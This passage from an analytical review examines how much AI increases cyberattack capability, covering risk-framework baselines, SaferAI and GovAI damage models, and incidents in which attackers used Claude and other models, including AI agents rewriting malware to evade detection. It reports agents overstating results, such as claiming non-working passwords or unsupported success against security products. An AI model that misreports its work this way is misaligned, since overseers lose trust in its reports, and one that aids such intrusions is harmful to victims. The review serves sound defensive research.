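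Jackson and colleagues warn that if companies' safety frameworks compare each model with earlier AI rather than with people or non-AI tools, the companies may come to treat growing potential for harm as normal progress. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described a similar problem as a "boiling frog." Stelling and colleagues add that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken everyone's standards over time.

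Companies don't need bad intentions for this to happen, because small increases compound, as Tse and colleagues warned. If each release multiplies attackers' productivity by *g*, the total passes a fixed limit *L* after *n* releases, where

*n* > ln *L* / ln *g*

OpenAI's 2023 draft sets a limit at a doubling of attackers' productivity. If each new model raises productivity by only 5% over a rival company's latest model, the total increase passes that limit after 15 releases. No model would come near the limit when compared only with the rival's latest.

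A moving baseline, which compares a new model with an earlier one, is better for catching sudden jumps. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never got into AISI's Zero Energy network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished.

Supporters of moving baselines can reply that a fixed baseline stops reflecting the choices companies face. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, writes that today's advanced capability may become commonplace defensive practice. A company deciding on a release in 2026 can't take away the tools attackers have gained since 2021. If attackers can already download an equally good model, withholding another one prevents little harm and may deprive defenders of a useful tool.

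A fixed baseline also becomes easier to beat even if AI doesn't improve, because old exploits stop working and don't cover new flaws. Eventually almost any competent model would beat 2021 tools on a modern target, and the threshold would no longer separate dangerous models from ordinary ones.

The reply is convincing for a single release but weaker as a rule for the whole industry. If every company reasons this way, none will hold back. Shevlane and Dafoe raised the same problem about researchers who publish because they expect someone else to do so soon.

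Companies don't have to choose one baseline, because the two comparisons add up:

uplift over the tools of 2021 = uplift over the best available model + what that model already added

In the invented example, 33 = 3 + 30. The company's decision changes the 3 points, but the 33 points are a better guide to how strong the safeguards on models of this kind should be. When the first number is small and the second is large, most of the problem comes from models that are already available. One company can't fix that by holding back its next release, but a government could set rules for all companies.

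A threshold based on ability alone, like OpenAI's "Critical" level, has no AI baseline that can rise, so it avoids the problem of a large increase in risk going unnoticed because each step is small. But the defences a model must overcome to meet the threshold can still change. OpenAI refers to "hardened" systems and Meta to security best practices, and the Frontier Model Forum says there is limited consensus on what counts as best practice. If defenders use AI to secure their systems, a model that once met such a threshold might no longer do so. That is reasonable, since the harm a model can do depends on the defences it faces.

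In its advice on testing, the Forum suggests using training compute to identify models that need attention, then comparing them with a reference model. For cyber thresholds, it recommends checking whether a model performs tasks "significantly better than other available baseline resources". Those resources could be a search engine, a full hacking toolkit or another AI model, so a company following this advice would still need to specify which to use.

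### SaferAI's estimate of yearly damage

Thresholds say when a company should act, but not how much damage it would prevent. Murray and colleagues, whose project the non-profit SaferAI led, try to estimate the damage from each of their nine kinds of attack. For each one, they multiply four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

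The chance of success is itself the product of the chances at each stage. In an invented example, 50 groups each make ten attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, so the expected damage is $4 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, the chance of success by 25% and the damage per success by 10%, the expected damage nearly doubles to $7.9 million a year.

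SaferAI's method has three main steps.

1. **Set a baseline.** The researchers estimate each factor for a world where attackers get little or no help from AI. They use past cases and figures from security companies, government agencies, the police and the press. A cybersecurity expert then reviews each model.
2. **Adjust for AI.** Estimators look at the hardest test task that an AI system can solve and judge what each factor would be if attackers had that system. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards.
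3. **Combine the estimates.** Each estimator gives a range as well as a best guess. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and multiplies them, which produces a range for the total damage.

The attackers in the historical data already had search engines, scanners and attack frameworks, so the baseline includes these tools without anyone having to list them. This is a sensible way to represent what attackers do, but it can't show how much each tool contributed.

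Most of the baseline data cover roughly the two or three years before the December 2025 report. SaferAI argues that AI was too weak to matter much for most of that time, noting that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024. If AI was already helping some attackers, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift is too low.

Nine human experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Each expert made 50 estimates per round, judging ten factors at five levels of AI ability. This was too slow to repeat for every scenario, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts for the others. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

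With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, which were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. AI that could solve the hardest tasks used in the study raised the totals further. No single factor of the four was the main cause in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause in any.

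The two falls probably say little about AI. Claude's explanations did mention that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But Claude also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average even when the best guess rises. For quantities such as damage, the model calculates the average as

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

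Suppose the baseline range runs from 0 to 100 with a most likely value of 10, and the range with AI runs from 5 to 20 with a most likely value of 12. The most likely value rises by a fifth with AI, but the average falls by almost half, from 23.3 to 12.2.

The largest increase, for phishing by amateurs, is also doubtful. Claude justified it partly by AI's ability to write personalised emails, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda's figures suggest that writing the email was never the hard part. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimators had to infer it from skill at breaking into software.

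Human experts and Claude mostly agreed about the chance of success at each stage, but Claude's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In the one scenario that both estimated, the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times Claude's. The totals for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, though nobody has checked either set of estimates against real attacks. The experts also made some odd judgments. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

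Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and the uncertainty is large enough to justify that. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than those of October 2025, so the higher set of estimates is probably closer to the present.

SaferAI compares every AI system with the same baseline, a world without significant AI use, so small improvements in AI can't become part of it. But the baseline still goes out of date as attackers change their methods. Murray and colleagues give the example of the Cl0p ransomware group, which used to encrypt victims' files as well as steal them, but now increasingly just steals them. Researchers would have to keep updating the baseline for such changes, while leaving out any that AI caused.

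### The scarce part of a computer worm

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studied one kind of attack in more depth, asking how much AI could increase the damage from worms that encrypt or destroy data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

They argue that the scarce input for such a worm is an "elite exploit", meaning one that works remotely, gives the attacker at least administrator control, needs no action by the victim and works on more than 10 million systems. Finding victims is easy by comparison. WannaCry used a network scanner that tried random internet addresses, much as Slammer had in 2003.

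Prices and history support this. Staff at the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, the exploit used in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms. Brokers now pay $1–7 million for an elite exploit, whereas code that encrypts or wipes files sells for about $1,000, and the other software in the two worms was free. After a hacking group leaked EternalBlue in April 2017, WannaCry appeared within a month and NotPetya in June. Halstead and Righetti know of no other major worm attacks since 2009.

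But an exploit wasn't enough on its own. Anyone could download EternalBlue after the leak, yet these worms came from North Korea and Russia rather than from any of the far more numerous independent hackers. Even North Korea's code contained many errors. Russia may also have had its own elite exploits and preferred to save them for spying, in which case the leak gave it an exploit it didn't mind losing. Future attackers might also manage without an elite exploit, for example by combining many weaker ones.

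If GovAI is right about the bottleneck, an AI model that only improves scanning would hardly change this risk. A model that writes elite exploits could change it a lot, especially since it would probably also be good at writing the rest of the worm.

GovAI's risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that they could launch such a worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to, which gives a yearly chance of attack *p*. Then

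expected damage from the first major worm = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₅)] × damage per attack

Halstead and Righetti calculated this for a baseline with no further improvement in AI and for a world where AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. The two results differed by roughly $1–10 billion a year.

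Cybersecurity experts and people with a strong forecasting record also estimated the risk directly in a survey. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% with such AI, 3.5 times the experts' baseline estimate. The median forecaster put it at 15%, three times the forecasters' baseline. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so these figures are rough.

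The survey's estimate of how much damage AI would add depends heavily on the baseline. The median expert expected about $15 billion in total damage a year without better AI and $67 billion with it, an increase of $52 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider the $15 billion implausible, because past worms suggest only about $1 billion a year. If the true baseline is $1 billion and the experts were right that AI would multiply the damage by about 4.5, the increase is only $3.5 billion.

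GovAI's baseline also differs from SaferAI's because it includes the AI of 2025. Models then were good at finding flaws but weak at writing exploits, and the median expert didn't expect the elite-exploit scenario to happen until 2031. Halstead and Righetti now think that forecast looks too conservative. They don't believe the scenario had happened when they wrote, because no version of Claude Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was public, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version would be enough for it to happen.

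If someone repeats the survey after a model like that becomes freely available, the "no further improvement in AI" baseline will be much more dangerous. The estimated uplift from the next model could then be smaller than in the first survey, even though total risk had grown.

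## What AI has added in recorded attacks

Since 2024, AI companies and security firms have published accounts of attackers using AI. Unlike trials and risk estimates, these describe attacks on real victims. But nobody ran the same attacks without AI, so readers have to judge the uplift by looking at which parts of the work older tools did.

### The first reports

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly looked up public information, translated text, fixed coding errors and did basic programming. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) compared one Chinese group's questions to using a search engine. The North Korean group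 asked about a Windows flaw that was already public.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond public tools that don't use AI. This is the right baseline, but OpenAI took the conclusion from earlier tests with outside experts, and the five cases were merely consistent with it. State groups already have skilled staff, so these cases were unlikely to show how much a beginner could gain.

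OpenAI later said much the same about a wider range of users, including scammers. In WPTV's *Evolution, not revolution*, Michael Flossman of OpenAI said that users in every case the company had disrupted got "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities".

### Espionage with common tools

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

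The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, including network scanners, password crackers and frameworks for attacking databases. The code it wrote itself mostly connected these tools to Claude, which chose what to run next and interpreted the results. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professional, so its staff could probably have used the same tools themselves. AI saved them labour and let them work on many targets at once.

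In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. At ten minutes per four-hour job, one operator could in principle supervise 24 jobs at once. The real number was probably lower because people had to check Claude's claims, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as an important discovery.

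Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins among the 30 targets. Nobody knows how many a human team would have managed against the same targets, so the case doesn't show whether AI raised or lowered the success rate.

Some security specialists wanted more evidence. Readers commenting on Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) discussed a complaint that Anthropic had not published technical traces that defenders could look for on their networks. One reader replied that such traces might matter less when attackers use common tools. That may be true for detection, but traces would also have let outsiders check Anthropic's account.

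### Six hundred firewalls

A campaign in early 2026 is better evidence about less skilled attackers. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Amazon rated the attacker's own technical skill as low to medium.

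The attacker got into the firewalls by scanning for login pages exposed to the internet and trying common passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls themselves. Mirai had taken over far more devices in the same basic way without AI. Six hundred firewalls in 39 days is about 15 a day, which isn't remarkable for automated password guessing.

AI seems to have helped more with the later stages of the attack. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write programs, including ones that sorted the stolen settings and explored the networks behind the firewalls. Those programs ran an open-source port scanner and an open-source vulnerability scanner. AWS says so much custom software would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. The attacker took complete password databases from several organisations.

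The attacker also noted repeated failures against patched or well-protected systems. When a plan failed, the attacker could not fix the exploit or think of another approach, and usually moved on to an easier victim. AI therefore let this attacker work at a larger scale with less programming skill, but it didn't replace an expert. The attack predates the models that solved Zero Energy, so a beginner with a newer model might get further.

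### Newer cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, four of which appear in the table below. The fifth case is a series of break-ins at Mexican government agencies, which the security company Gambit Security investigated. The sixth is a ransomware operator. Sophos, another security company, found the operator's test laboratory inside a customer's network. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes how about a dozen AI agents wrote malware there and tested it against security products.

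| Case | Targets | Operators | Older tools and methods | Main gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations | Skilled, apparently state-linked | Phishing, custom malware | Speed |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Many companies; one breach exposed about 200 of the victim's customers | Criminals of varying discipline | Stolen passwords and keys, mass scanning | Speed and scale |
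| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations | Included two computing undergraduates | Asset search engine, code-analysis tools | Scale and new exploits |
| French-speaking hacktivist | 42, with access to at least 14 | One person | Public attack frameworks, stolen AI accounts | Less need for staff, and a new exploit |
| Mexican government | At least nine agencies | One person or a small group | Manual intrusion techniques | Speed |
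| Ransomware operator | Not published | Able to build a test laboratory | Published attack techniques | Speed |

The last column is a judgement based on the published accounts, since nobody measured the gains.

Attacks by ShinyHunters affiliates show how AI can speed up a familiar crime. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used an existing program to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

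The Russian group used AI to avoid detection. When a security product recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer recognised it. Skilled programmers have always been able to do this, but it took time, and defenders relied on that delay. Sophos saw similar work by the ransomware operator and estimated that AI had cut weeks of testing to days. According to the agents' notes, they succeeded against nearly all the security products, but Sophos found that the evidence didn't fully support this. Sophos sells one of those products, so it isn't neutral, but its finding is more plausible because Claude made similar false claims in the Chinese campaign of 2025.

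Accounts of the Mexican case differ on how many people took part. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* (2026) refers to a small group, while Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records* (2026) attributes the attack to one person. The number of people affects any estimate of uplift, because if four people did the work in ten weeks, each did on average a quarter of what one person would have done alone in that time.

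News reports can also make operators sound less skilled than they were. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) attributes the Chinese-speaking group's exploits to two undergraduates, but Anthropic says only that two of the operators were undergraduates. One of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so the case is poor evidence of what AI can do for a complete beginner.

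### Custom tools and common techniques

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK and gives each account a risk score out of 100.

| Part of the score | Maximum points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
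| Threat | 35 | Intent, technical sophistication, links to known attackers, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how the person accessed it |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or possible consequences |

Claude grades technical sophistication from the operator's prompts and use of tools. The grade depends on the expertise required, the operator's skill, the depth of the work and whether the tools are custom-made or off-the-shelf.

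AI makes that last distinction harder to interpret, because custom tools are now weaker evidence of a skilled programmer. The FortiGate attacker had many custom tools but could not repair an exploit. If Claude wrote a tool, its existence may be evidence of uplift rather than of the operator's skill.

Guru and colleagues found that technical sophistication correlated only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). They conclude that skill weakly predicts how much uplift someone gets. But the score doesn't measure anyone's results against what they could have done with a search engine or Metasploit. The weak correlation shows that skilled and unskilled users made similarly risky use of Claude, though they may have gained different amounts from it.

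The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but according to the paper, better detection may also have contributed to the rise. The sample included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so it may not represent everyone Anthropic banned.

About two thirds of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks by developing malware. Only 6.5% used it during attacks to move between machines inside a victim's network, and these accounts had above-average risk scores.

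Verizon and Anthropic analysed 793 attackers for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The blog post *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst* reports that the median technique already appeared in 55 known pieces of malware, and that fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. TechTarget also gives the 2.5% figure.

This is good evidence that attackers mostly used AI for familiar kinds of work. It doesn't show that they could have done the work without AI, because a technique can appear in 55 pieces of malware that a beginner can't obtain or use.

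The categories are also too broad to show whether an exploit is new. Breaking in through a flaw in a public website is one ATT&CK technique, whether the exploit comes from Exploit-DB or is new. The French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw, which worked on at least four websites. The Chinese-speaking group's agents found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month. These examples are consistent with Anthropic's statement that none of its 2026 cases depended on an entirely novel technique, but an exploit database could not have supplied the WordPress exploit or exploits for the possible new flaws in network equipment.

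### How common AI-driven attacks are

Researchers can use honeypots to look for AI agents among ordinary attacks. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* contains hidden instructions that an AI agent might follow but an ordinary script would ignore. It also checks the timing of the responses. By December 2025 it had recorded about 16.6 million interactions. Of these, 14 passed the hidden-instruction test, about one in 1.2 million, and three of those also passed the timing test. The 14 came from seven internet addresses.

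*Hunting for AI hackers*, an account of the project's first three months, reports a similar rate and no meaningful difference between the types of attack that AI agents and other attackers used.

These figures could greatly understate the number of agents, because many agents may have ignored the instructions. If the test detects a share *d* of AI interactions, then

true number of AI interactions = number detected / *d*

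Even if the honeypot caught only 1% of AI agents, the true number would be 1,400, or about one interaction in 12,000. Simple scripts that connect repeatedly also skew the comparison. One address made more than 156,000 attempts, while a capable agent might need only a few.

A bigger problem is that the honeypot can only detect models that read its replies. The FortiGate attacker used AI to write programs that ran by themselves, and the honeypot would have counted their connections as ordinary attacks. So Palisade's results suggest that AI agents rarely controlled indiscriminate attacks directly in 2025, but don't show how often attackers used AI to prepare. The results also don't cover most of 2026 or attacks on chosen victims.

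*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a honeypot that offers something valuable, such as login details, and makes the agent write a short text or complete other steps to get it. It doesn't need the agent to obey hidden instructions. In tests with 15 models, the system correctly identified the agent's model about 90% of the time. The researchers ran those agents themselves, so the result doesn't show how common AI agents are in real attacks, but a large deployment of the honeypot could help to measure that.

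Nobody yet has a reliable figure for how much AI has added to recorded attacks. Sophos says AI assistance often leaves no visible sign and is probably more common than any security company can prove. It also says that fully autonomous AI-driven campaigns remain unconfirmed at scale.

### Why incidents can't give a precise figure for uplift

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. The harm without AI is a guess in every case. Amazon's claim that the FortiGate campaign would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team is plausible, but Amazon saw only what happened with AI.

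Comparing an attacker's work before and after adopting AI could help show what AI added. A Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report used to break into hotel booking and financial companies, then used AI to attack about 30 AI companies in four days. If investigators knew how many companies the criminal had attacked in a typical week before using AI, they could estimate how much the number rose. Anthropic doesn't give that number, and the change of target would complicate the comparison.

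AI companies also see only part of an attack. Anthropic could observe the Chinese campaign's use of Claude but not its use of other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers typically combine AI with traditional tools and may use different models at different points. Palo Alto Networks relays reports that attackers in the Mexican case and related attacks used several models to troubleshoot problems. No AI company can observe someone running a downloaded model on their own computer.

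The published cases are also unusual. Anthropic chose notable and novel ones, and says they aren't typical misuse. If thousands of people had tried similar attacks and failed, these reports would look the same. But investigators often learn about AI use because an attacker was careless. Amazon found the FortiGate attacker's plans on a publicly accessible server, and Sophos could examine its case because the operator had left the test laboratory on a customer's network. More careful attackers may have gained more from AI without anyone finding out.

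The publishers have commercial interests too. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. Anthropic, which sells AI for defence, ended its account of the 2025 campaign by urging security teams to use it. In 2024, OpenAI had a reason to say that its models added little. But it is embarrassing for a company to admit that criminals used its product, so the basic facts in the AI companies' reports are probably more reliable than their claims about what the incidents mean.

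### Does speed count?

Sceptics say that AI has mostly made old attacks faster. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) describes "the acceleration of existing methods", and says that most successful intrusions still begin with known, preventable weaknesses such as exposed services and unpatched equipment. The FortiGate case fits this description because requiring a second login step, such as a code from a phone, would have stopped the attacker from getting in with a guessed password.

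Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that cheaper attacks matter because a shortage of skilled attackers, rather than of vulnerable organisations, has limited the number of attacks. In the UK, for example, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, and 32% had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many organisations without these protections have been safe mainly because they weren't worth an attacker's time.

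In a simple version of this argument, an attack is worthwhile if

chance of success × payoff > cost of the attack

Suppose an attack on a small company has a 5% chance of earning $20,000, for an expected return of $1,000. If it takes $3,000 of skilled labour, a rational criminal won't attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $300, the average profit is $700, so the company becomes worth attacking even though the chance of success is still 5%.

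Speed can also raise the chance of success, because attackers often have to finish before someone notices them. Suppose defenders take 24 hours on average to notice an intrusion, with the same chance of noticing it in every hour. The chance that an attacker finishes a job lasting *t* hours in time is

P(finish before detection) = e^(−*t*/24)

The figure is 14% for a 48-hour job but 88% for a three-hour job. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. AI may also generate more noticeable network activity, which would attract attention sooner and reduce the advantage.

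How much attackers gain from speed therefore depends on whether labour and time were the bottleneck. The incident reports suggest that they often were during the intrusion, but this is less clear for the work that follows. Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from the attacks. If negotiating a ransom takes a criminal a week per victim, breaking into ten times as many companies won't bring in ten times as many ransoms. AI may start to speed up that work as well. In one recent ransomware case, Sophos strongly suspects that the attackers used AI to write a detailed analysis of the stolen data, which they used to pressure the victim to pay.
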